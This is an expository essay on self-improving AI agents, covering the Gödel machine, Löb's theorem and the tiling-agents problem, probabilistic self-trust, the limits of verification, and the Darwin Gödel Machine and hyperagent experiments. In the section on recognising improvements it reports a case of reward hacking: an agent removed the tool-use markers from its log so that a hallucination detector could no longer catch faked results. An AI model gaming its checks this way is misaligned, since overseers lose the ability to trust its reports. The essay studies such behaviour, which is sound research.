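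There is some reason to think Rule 30 will eventually be coarse-grained. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that nearly all automata can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, because a short rule governs even very large blocks. Their evidence is numerical, and the coarse-grainings may be trivial ones that map everything to white.

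They also point out that the system determines which coarse-grainings are valid, and an observer can only choose among those. An agent that studies itself may therefore find an exact and simple law about how its attention moves between topics, when it wanted to know whether a change would make it dishonest.

### An agent that chooses a predictable design

Unlike an automaton, which can't change its rule, an agent that can redesign itself might replace the parts of itself that it can't predict with parts that it can. Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend a similar approach to the designers of AI models.

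An agent cannot be as efficient as possible and also predict every answer it will give. Zwirn and Delahaye remark that nobody can predict the result of a computation that already runs by the fastest method. Suppose an agent spends an hour on each investment decision, then discovers a formula that always gives the same answer in six minutes. It can now predict its decisions. But it would do better to decide with the formula, and then it would again have no quicker way of knowing what it will decide. If it keeps the hour-long method in order to be predictable, it uses ten times as much computation as it needs. Every exact shortcut for self-prediction is also a faster way to think, so an agent that keeps improving its efficiency will tend to adopt its shortcuts as its normal methods and lose the ability to predict itself with them.

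Rough predictions don't have this problem. If the formula matched the full hour's answer only 95 per cent of the time, the agent could use it to plan around the likely result, and might still want the full hour for important decisions.

Building a system from simple parts doesn't guarantee that it will be easy to predict. Each cell of Rule 30 follows a table of only eight outcomes, but the way the cells combine makes the pattern hard to predict. Rule 90 is easy to predict because its patterns can be added together. If we run it from two different starting rows and mark the places where exactly one of the two results is black, we get the same pattern as if we had combined the starting rows in that way first. We can therefore break any starting row into single black cells, use the formula for a single black cell on each, and combine the answers. Rule 30 lacks this property because its outcome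 also depends on whether at least one of two cells is black.

The property that makes Rule 90 predictable also limits what it can compute. Each cell it produces is black exactly when a certain group of starting cells contains an odd number of black ones. No machine with this property can compute whether two particular cells are both black. An agent built entirely this way could not check that two conditions hold at once, so it could not be intelligent. Designs between these extremes exist, but there is a trade-off between how predictably parts combine and how much they can compute.

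Another approach is to keep a powerful, unpredictable part and put a simple one next to it. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow the predictable Rule 128, so we can easily forecast the digits if we ignore the letters. This only works because the letters never affect the digits, which means the computing power of Rule 110 contributes nothing to them. Similarly, an agent whose actions depended only on its predictable part would get no benefit from its powerful part.

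A practical design would let the clever part act only within limits that the simple part enforces, as a chess program's move generator allows only legal moves. Suppose the clever part of a delivery robot chooses the speed, and a simple governor that the clever part can't tamper with cuts the motor above 30 kilometres an hour. The robot then does worse whenever going faster would have been better. That loss may be tiny on crowded streets but large on an empty road.

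How much extra work a guarantee takes also depends on whether good answers are easy to check. Sorting a million names takes roughly 20 million comparisons, and confirming that the list is in order takes 999,999. An agent can therefore use any sorting method, however obscure, and guarantee that it never passes on a badly sorted list with about 5 per cent more work. No similarly quick check is known for whether a chess move is the best one or a business plan is sound. For such tasks an agent could guarantee that the move is legal or that the plan stays within the budget, but it would have to rely on testing to judge quality.

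An agent that makes its design predictable therefore gives up anywhere from almost none to nearly all of its ability, depending on what it wants to predict. Guarantees about what it will never do can require little sacrifice, while exact forecasts of its decisions require it to give up at least the time that a faster method would have saved. An agent that starts as a trained network would have to give up more, because it would need to find out what the network does before it could replace any of it with something simpler. Rivals that don't make their designs predictable may or may not gain an advantage, depending on how soon their mistakes harm them.

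A predictable design would also leave less of the selection slack that comes from ignorance. An agent that rebuilt itself from parts it understood would have to decide whether to include a trait such as a love of gossip.

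## The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after a proof

An agent that can't predict its successor's individual acts may still be able to prove something about all of them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber based a design on this idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

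### How the machine works

The machine starts with two programs. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that the designers write in advance. The axioms cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the initial software, symbol by symbol
- the environment, as far as the designers know how it responds
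- the cost of each action, and the inputs that count as reward
- the goal, which is usually to maximise expected reward over the rest of the machine's life
- ordinary mathematics, including arithmetic and probability

The second item gives the machine a complete description of its own initial design. The machine can contain this description for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

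The search then works as follows.

1. The machine runs many short programs that write proofs. Such a program can add an axiom or apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, but it has no instruction for inserting a formula of its own choosing. Every line therefore follows from the axioms.
2. The same programs can write a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of memory.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that the machine's utility will be higher if it switches to the rewrite at a certain time t than if it doesn't.
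4. If t hasn't passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine doesn't switch at t, the searcher continues, and the machine may adopt a better rewrite later. The target theorem has to take this into account.

Suppose the machine runs for a million steps and earns a point for every step it spends pressing a lever. Its initial solver begins with a long preparation that earns nothing. The searcher finds a rewrite that takes 100 steps to install and then presses the lever until the end, for 999,900 points. If the searcher would find another rewrite ten steps later that installs in 50 steps, then waiting would earn 999,940 points. The target theorem for the first rewrite is then false, and a machine with true axioms will never prove it. Even if no better rewrite were coming, the machine would need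 a limit on what waiting could gain to prove the theorem, such as an axiom that every installation takes at least 100 steps. Each step of delay would then lose a point, and the proof would be short.

The machine can also observe itself while it runs by copying the contents of part of its memory into a proof as a theorem, with the time attached. This may be much faster than deriving those contents from its initial state. It doesn't work for some values, such as the counter that holds the position of the next instruction, which changes while the machine reads it. Schmidhuber compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The machine can sometimes deduce such a value by analysing its code instead.

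### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that switching to it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the option of waiting includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't adopt a small improvement that would prevent a larger one it was about to find.

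This guarantee is weaker than its name suggests. The rewrite only has to be better than what this particular searcher would have found, so there may be a much better program that the searcher could not find.

The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true, and consistent axioms can be false. Suppose the designers wrongly included an axiom that the lever never jams. The machine could then prove that it should press the lever for ever and delete its proof searcher to save time. If the lever then jammed, the machine would have no way to reconsider. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about, including that their models must fit inside that world. A Gödel machine can hold an exact description of its own code, but its axioms about everything else must be much rougher.

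### What the machine has to leave alone

The search can be extremely slow. Each proof-writing program gets a share of the running time that depends on its length. If the programming language has 100 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10^40. Schmidhuber proves that his search is slower than the fastest suitable program only by a constant factor, but for a program of this length the factor is around 10^40. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a better one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof in favour of the replacement.

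The machine will also miss some improvements however long it searches. Gödel's theorems apply to its axioms, so Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore changes whose usefulness it can't prove. Engineers often adopt unproved improvements after testing them, which weakens his argument that this limit shouldn't worry us because humans can't do much about such changes either. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber wrote with Wang, Piękos and others, uses benchmark results in place of proofs.

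Schmidhuber has a better reply to the objection that, by Rice's theorem, improvement is undecidable in general. A real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime, so a theorem about infinitely many inputs is often irrelevant. The machine also doesn't need to calculate the utility of changing itself or of staying the same, only to prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

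Selection slack depends partly on how the machine treats changes that would neither help nor harm it. The standard design keeps a trait such as a love of gossip unless it can prove that it would do better without the trait. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that makes any change it can prove is harmless, so it might remove a love of gossip even if the trait did no harm. Both versions would keep a trait whose effects are too complex for a proof, though a rival that relied on tests might remove it.

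### Löb's theorem

The lever-pressing rewrite is easy to approve because the rewritten machine never has to reason again. Most useful rewrites would leave the machine still looking for proofs and acting on them. Their value depends partly on whether what the machine later proves will be true, and a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb limits what a formal system can prove about that.

Write F ⊢ P for "F proves P", and □P for the arithmetical statement, inside F, that F proves P. Löb's theorem is:

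If F ⊢ (□P → P), then F ⊢ P.

In words, F can prove "if F proves P, then P is true" only when F can prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts F would accept that claim for every statement P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves □P → P but doesn't prove P. Add "P is false" to F as a new axiom, and call the result F*. F* is consistent because F doesn't prove P. F* still proves □P → P, so it proves that □P is false, meaning that F doesn't prove P. F* can also prove that if F doesn't prove P, then F* is consistent. F* therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent system.

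### Why an agent can't approve a successor like itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-redesign in a 2013 draft, "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". They asked whether an agent could approve a successor with the same standards, whether that successor could approve another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as an agent tiling itself, the way identical tiles cover a floor.

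Suppose an agent controls a dam and acts only when it has a proof from its axioms, F, that the action won't flood the town. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms on a computer a thousand times faster. It is hard to think of a safer upgrade. To approve it, the agent needs to prove that none of the successor's actions will flood the town. The natural argument is:

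1. The successor will take an action only if F proves that the action is safe.
2. If F proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. It has to prove the second in F, because it accepts only proofs in F. By Löb's theorem, F proves the second step for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. F presumably doesn't prove that opening every gate during a storm is safe, so it can't prove the second step for that action either. The agent therefore can't rule out that F, and so its successor, will one day "prove" that opening every gate is safe.

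The agent can avoid this problem if the successor has few options. For example, if the successor can choose only among ten gate settings, and F proves that all ten are safe, the agent can approve the successor without trusting its proofs. But a faster successor is most useful when it can find safe actions that the agent hasn't considered yet.

Giving the agent an axiom that whatever its own axioms prove is true wouldn't help. If a system contains "if this system proves P, then P" for every P, then by Löb's theorem it proves every P, including that every action is safe. Yudkowsky describes a milder version of this problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed eventually, and each day it can press it or leave it to the next day's version of itself. If it can argue that the next version will act only on a proof that someone will press the button, it can conclude that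 leaving the job to that version is safe. If every later version reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

Schmidhuber writes that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all later self-changes that follow from the rewrite. This is correct, but Löb's theorem makes such proofs hard to find when the new version will keep acting on its own proofs. Some rewrites can avoid this problem. For example, if a rewrite only speeds up the proof searcher, the machine may be able to show that the old and new versions would find the same proofs in the same order. If it can also show that acting sooner never hurts, it doesn't need to know whether those proofs are sound.

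### A chain of weaker theories

An agent can't prove that its own axioms are trustworthy, but it can prove this about weaker ones. Let F0 be an ordinary set of axioms. F1 consists of F0 plus "if F0 proves P, then P" for every statement P. F2 adds the same kind of axioms about F1, and so on. Each system can prove that the one before it is trustworthy, so an agent that starts with F3 can have three generations of descendants, which use F2, F1 and F0.

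| Agent | Its axioms | A successor it can trust |
|---|---|---|
| First | F3 | One that uses F2 |
| Second | F2 | One that uses F1 |
| Third | F1 | One that uses F0 |
| Fourth | F0 | None that relies on F0's proofs |

The fourth agent can still approve a successor if it can prove each of the successor's possible actions safe, but it can't trust the successor's judgement.

Starting with a higher-numbered system delays the end. An agent that starts with F1000 has a thousand handovers, which last 83 years if it redesigns itself once a month but under 17 hours if it does so every minute. An agent could also start with Fω, which combines all the numbered systems. It could then approve a successor that uses any numbered system, such as F-one-billion, but from then on the number can only fall. Logicians also use infinite indexes larger than ω, but any falling sequence of them still ends after finitely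 many steps.

Each successor also has a weaker theory than its parent, so it can't prove the safety of some safe actions that its parent could. This may rarely matter for a dam, because the lost theorems are mostly about logic itself. The end of the chain is a more serious problem, and greater intelligence doesn't help with it. A cleverer agent only finds proofs in F faster, and Löb's theorem applies to F at any search speed.

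### Axioms from outside

The simplest remedy is for someone else to supply new axioms. When the dam's controller reaches F0, its human operators could add the axioms of F1 and let it continue. They could do this as often as necessary, so the controller would never run out of approvals.

The drawback is that someone has to decide, without a proof from F0, that F0 is trustworthy. The operators probably have good reasons to trust it, such as a long record of mathematics without contradictions. An agent could add the axioms itself for the same reasons, but then it would no longer be relying only on proofs when it changes itself. If F0 were inconsistent, the agent could prove that any action was safe, including opening all the gates.

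### Trusting a successor without predicting it

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people can't foresee in detail what a much greater intelligence will do. Anyone who could always predict a chess champion's next move could play as well as the champion, but a spectator who can't do that can still be confident that the champion will beat a beginner. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares's 2015 report "Vingean Reflection" gave the name in its title to the task of reasoning reliably about successors whose actions one can't predict. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it among four problems in designing highly reliable agents. The others are realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows.

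Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that the standard model of a rational agent, which compares the expected results of all its options, leaves this problem out. Such an ideal agent would already have worked out what its successor would do. Agents that use proofs are a better model because they can reason from a general description of the successor, such as "it acts only on proofs of safety", without listing its actions. The two doubted that real agents would ever rely on proofs alone, but thought this was the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

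A solution would have to let an agent trust its successor because of how the successor chooses, without knowing what it will choose. Löb's theorem makes that kind of trust difficult for an agent that relies on proofs.

### Trust short of certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. An agent might be 99 per cent sure that its successor's conclusions are true without having to believe every statement.

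"Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. For instance, it might give a 10 per cent probability that some distant digit of pi is 7. Its probabilities act as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Programs trade in this market, and the reasoner has to set its prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept erring in a pattern that a fast program could detect, the program could profit from it for ever.

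A reasoner that meets this condition comes to trust its future self. If it supposes that after more thinking it will give a statement a probability of at least 95 per cent, it already gives the statement roughly that probability or more. It also becomes almost certain that no proof up to a given length, even a very great one, derives a contradiction from its axioms. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the reasoner doesn't prove that its axioms are consistent.

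The guarantees hold only in the long run, and nobody can say in general when they start to apply. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that the algorithm's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to decide now whether to rebuild itself.

Small risks also add up over many redesigns. If each redesign has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a bad successor, the chance that a hundred redesigns all go well is about 37 per cent. If the chance of a bad successor is 0.01 per cent, it is about 99 per cent. An agent that relies on probabilities can keep redesigning itself for much longer than the chain of weaker theories allows, but it has to become more reliable as it goes.

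An agent can also want to change itself for reasons unrelated to its proofs. Demski and colleagues discuss a case in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10. So before the toss, an agent that would refuse to pay has a reason to rewrite itself as one that would.

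They therefore study agents that act in the way they would have wanted to commit to in advance, an approach called updateless decision theory. They prove that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent only needs to know the rule it will use for later choices, so the result holds even if it can't predict them.

The assumptions are strong. For example, each modification can change only one response to one situation, and it can't force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results as sketches, and they expect some restrictions to remain in any realistic version, because an agent that never sees all the consequences of a permanent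 change can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

### Is verification impossible?

Two papers from 2026 appear to rule out a self-improving agent that can verify itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a June preprint by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further technical conditions hold, no procedure can tell for every program whether its next version will keep the same status, safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

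Like Rice's theorem, this result is about a single procedure for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a procedure can check one fixed, finite system by searching through it, though in the worst case this would take far too long. But he concludes that only a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. For particular systems, that conclusion is wrong, as a small example shows.

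In this example, a program is safe if it answers every question with a number below 10. Version 0 answers 5 to question 0 and 4 to every other question. To make the next version, the rule shifts every answer to the next question, then answers question 0 with 99 if its old answer was 7 and with 4 otherwise. This rule can make a safe program unsafe, since it turns the program that always answers 7 into one that answers 99 to question 0. But if we start from version 0, version 1 answers 5 to question 1 and 4 to everything else, version 2 answers 5 to question 2 and 4 to everything else, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step for ever, but no version ever answers 7, and a proof of a few lines shows that every version is safe.

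The same reasoning works for a useful system with a fixed limiter, like the governor on the delivery robot's motor. If a limiter caps the flow from the dam and no redesign can affect the limiter, a proof that the flow stays within the cap holds however often the controller redesigns itself. Gumbau Mezquita allows for this kind of exception, writing that his theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself, although such a system loses some capacity for improvement.

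He also proves that for any finite schedule of tests, there is a series of programs that passes every test and breaks the rules elsewhere. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But he extends the conclusion to every verifier, arguing that a verifier must finish and so can inspect only finitely many answers. A verifier that reads the code doesn't need to inspect the answers one by one. For example, the proof about the limiter covers every request the controller could make.

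He also argues that only a general AI could adequately supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor, without end. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A clever system can search for the proof while a short program compares each line with the axioms and rules. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement as "proof-carrying code", and objects that it would prevent the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real drawback, but the chain of supervisors does end with a simple checker and a set of axioms, which somebody has to trust on other grounds.

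In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues against self-certification more directly. The paper defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, their frequencies, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar uses Rice's and Gödel's theorems to argue that no computable procedure can "soundly and completely" certify that an agent meets this definition, even if the agent runs the procedure itself. Self-improvement that depends on such a certificate would therefore be "ill-posed".

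The important words are "soundly and completely". A sound procedure never certifies an agent that doesn't qualify, and a complete one certifies every agent that does. The argument doesn't rule out a sound procedure that, like the halting detectors, may answer "don't know". Self-improvement also doesn't require an agent to certify its own general intelligence. A Gödel machine only compares one rewrite with waiting, according to a goal its designers wrote down.

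Majumdar also argues that a slight change in the mix of tasks can mean that an agent no longer counts as an AGI. This is a useful warning about the environment axioms, since a proof that a rewrite will do well on today's tasks may not apply to tomorrow's. How much a slight change matters depends on how far the agent is above the pass mark. If performance is an average score between 0 and 1, moving 1 per cent of the probability to other tasks lowers it by at most 0.01, so only an agent within 0.01 of the pass mark could fall below it.

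Researchers can also restrict self-change to make it easier to check, without requiring a full proof. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an agent built around a frozen language model. The agent can change the software around the model and a small added component that steers it. These limits let the designers measure how much each version's behaviour differs from the last and keep the difference within bounds.

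Any check takes time, however. If a new version starts work before its check is complete, nobody knows until the check ends whether it is safe, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that the only way to avoid this is to make the system wait. A Gödel machine always waits for its proof. By the time it finds one, a rival that tests its changes instead may be several versions ahead, and will probably stay ahead unless one of those versions goes badly wrong.

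## The Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes itself by trial

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests its changes to itself instead of proving them worthwhile, because such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. A new testing tool, for example, may help one language model and hinder another.

### An agent that edits its own code

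The system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and runs its tools. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view files or overwrite them whole, so the agent had to write out an entire file again to fix one line.

Each round of the search works as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but even a poor agent has some chance.
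2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then describes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and moves on to larger sets if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On 50 Polyglot tasks the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents learned to replace single passages in a file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model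 choose the best attempt.

This takes some self-understanding, but not much. The scaffold is ordinary code, which the agent can read in full, and o1's diagnosis is a rough explanation of why the agent failed. But the researchers used the language models through their makers' online services, so the agent couldn't read the numbers that make up its language model, its most important part. It was also bad at predicting the effects of its changes. On SWE-bench, only 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code.

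### What the gains depended on

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the newest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the agent making the changes never improves at making them, yet it produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary search, and recursive self-improvement can account for roughly the other 11 points. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point gap there is probably not due to chance.

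The archive matters because it keeps weak agents that may lead to better ones, a point *Studies On Slack* illustrated with its half-built eye. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent passed through agents that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only agents that improved on their parents would have lost them. Improvement by trial needs this slack because the system can't predict which bad change will make a good one possible. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, goes further and guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages.

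### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training. It also can't change the benchmark tasks, the scoring, the rules for choosing parents, or the procedure in which o1 writes the instructions for improvement. That procedure is tailored to coding, where an agent that writes better code is also better at rewriting itself. Learning to write better poems wouldn't help an agent rewrite itself in this way.

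*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the last of these procedures editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. The second part has access to the code and scores of earlier agents and chooses what to change.

The researchers tested this on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. Except for the hand-made solutions, the scores in the table are medians from five runs on tasks held back from the search.

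| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the proposing part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten by hand for each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

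The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored nothing for giving its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss in the right format would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine isn't statistically significant in either field. On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original system. They started lower and reached 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, against the original's 30.7.

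Another experiment tested hyperagents in a new field, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues froze the part that proposes changes and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The untrained version had a median score of 0, while a version that had developed on tasks involving papers and robots reached 0.630. Transferring only that version's part for proposing changes gave 0.620, and transferring only its part for solving tasks gave 0.100.

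Among other things, the hyperagents had learned to record scores across versions and keep notes on what had worked. According to one note, a change to the paper-review instructions had overcorrected, so that the agent accepted 94 per cent of papers. The next version added explicit grounds for rejection. The note is a small piece of self-explanation, a guess about what a change did and why, which the hyperagent reached by trial and then used to make fewer bad trials.

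After 200 rounds with all parts free to change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, not a significant difference. The experience gave them a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level they could eventually reach. The researchers write that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

The frozen language model may set that level. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, suggest that a better scaffold can widen the range of changes an agent can reach, but that the model still eventually limits it. Both claims are assumptions, and they have not run the experiment they propose to test the first. They also note that gains on a score with a maximum must eventually shrink. An agent at 50 per cent has only 50 points left to gain, so a flattening curve can mean either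 that the agent is no longer finding improvements or that its score is nearing the maximum.

Running more copies doesn't necessarily help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents, built from two models of one family with three kinds of feedback, on 55 programming tasks. Twenty-three of the tasks defeated at least half of the agents, and at least one defeated all 30. Agents with the same blind spots seem unlikely to supply the many small insights that Hanson thought progress needs.

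### Recognising an improvement

A system that improves by trial needs a test that shows whether a change works. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw such a test fail when they used their system to fix a language model that sometimes invented the results of tools it had never run. The scaffold logged special markers whenever the model really used a tool, and the scoring program treated those markers as evidence of faking if they appeared in the model's own text. After only two changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from the log. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring code.

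Luck can also inflate test scores. If 80 agents each have a true success rate of 20 per cent and each attempts 50 tasks, the best will probably score about 34 per cent. This may partly explain why the best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

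Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a general result about this kind of problem for an agent that learns from examples to sort things into two classes and can also change the set of rules it chooses from. The capacity of a set of rules is the largest number of examples for which the rules can produce every possible labelling. Suppose the examples are points on a line and each rule labels a point by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree 9 can fit any labels on any ten points, even random ones, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence that the rule will label an eleventh correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever its score improves may never stop raising it.

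The theorem concerns a standard guarantee in learning theory that, given enough examples, an agent will probably come close to the best rule available, wherever the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. They propose that an agent accept a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity under a cap that depends on the amount of training data. A limit on code length would be one crude cap. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of at most a million bits, so together they can't fit every labelling of more than a million examples.

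The proof assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, and it treats one kind of self-change at a time. The agent also makes a change only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its own measure of success, which makes it closer to a Gödel machine than to a Darwinian one. The danger still applies to agents that change by trial, because it comes from rewarding a good fit to limited evidence, and trial does this too. The larger caveat is that the guarantee covers even the worst possible source of examples, so an agent that loses it by letting its capacity grow without limit may still learn well in practice. Large neural networks, for example, have enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new examples.

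Noisy tests can also increase selection slack. Selection by trial can remove a love of gossip without anyone locating it in the agent, but small differences in performance are expensive to detect. If two agents each solve about half their tasks, showing with reasonable confidence that one is better by one percentage point takes around 20,000 attempts by each. Sixty SWE-bench attempts cost Zhang, Hu and colleagues about $350, so 20,000 would cost roughly $117,000 per agent. A trait that lowers an agent's score by less than the tests can detect might survive for a long time, although cheaper testing would make this less likely. Traits can also vanish by accident, as the ability to edit code did in about half of the new agents, and testing would not bring back a trait it doesn't measure.

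### Learning from one's own output

A language model might instead try to improve itself by writing its successor's training text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why this isn't enough. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If all of that text comes from the old model, perfect training would produce a copy that gives every text the same probability as the old model did.

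Imperfect training can have a worse effect, which is that outputs become less diverse over generations. In the simplest case, each generation takes a sample of outputs from the last and adopts their frequencies as its own. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as, in effect, the chance that two random outputs differ, and show that each generation loses on average 1/N of it when the sample size is N. With samples of 1,000, only about 37 per cent would remain after 1,000 generations. This calculation covers only resampling, and real networks may lose diversity faster or slower.

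Outside information can correct the drift, even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero. Suppose it makes up half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. The model's error then falls to 1 per cent of its original size after 99 updates and continues towards zero. But if the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

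The argument applies only to a successor that only imitates. A chess program can learn almost entirely from games against itself, because the rules determine who won. A system that writes its own mathematical proofs can learn from them if a proof checker rejects the bad ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine isn't a counterexample either, since its benchmarks come with tests that it didn't write. Zenil and colleagues accept this, but they think the difficulty lies in broad self-improvement, where the method of judging results has to improve too, and no fixed standard guarantees that the new method is better than the old one.

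Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank the signals a system can learn from, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided judgment of its own work at the bottom, and observe that the strongest demonstrated gains come where the signal is strongest. People still audit the results of nearly all the systems surveyed. The ranking seems right, but one person classified the papers, and the survey covers only what AI companies publish about their own practice.

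### Improving networks that nobody can fully explain

AI developers already improve their systems largely by training and measurement. At each step of training, a computer works out whether raising or lowering each of a network's numbers slightly would reduce the error on the current examples, then adjusts them all. This gives developers some knowledge of how tiny changes would affect the measured error, but not of what a particular number is for. After training, they compare the finished networks on tests and keep the training methods that produced the better ones.

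This has worked well without a full explanation of the networks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

AI systems now do part of this work. The AI company Anthropic says that its model Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Chen and colleagues and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues both cite this figure, which is self-reported and doesn't measure who had the ideas. Chen and colleagues also relay Anthropic's view that choosing which problems matter is still the bottleneck. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it instant, the project still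 takes 60 per cent as long as before, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, so writing most of the code doesn't meet its definition.

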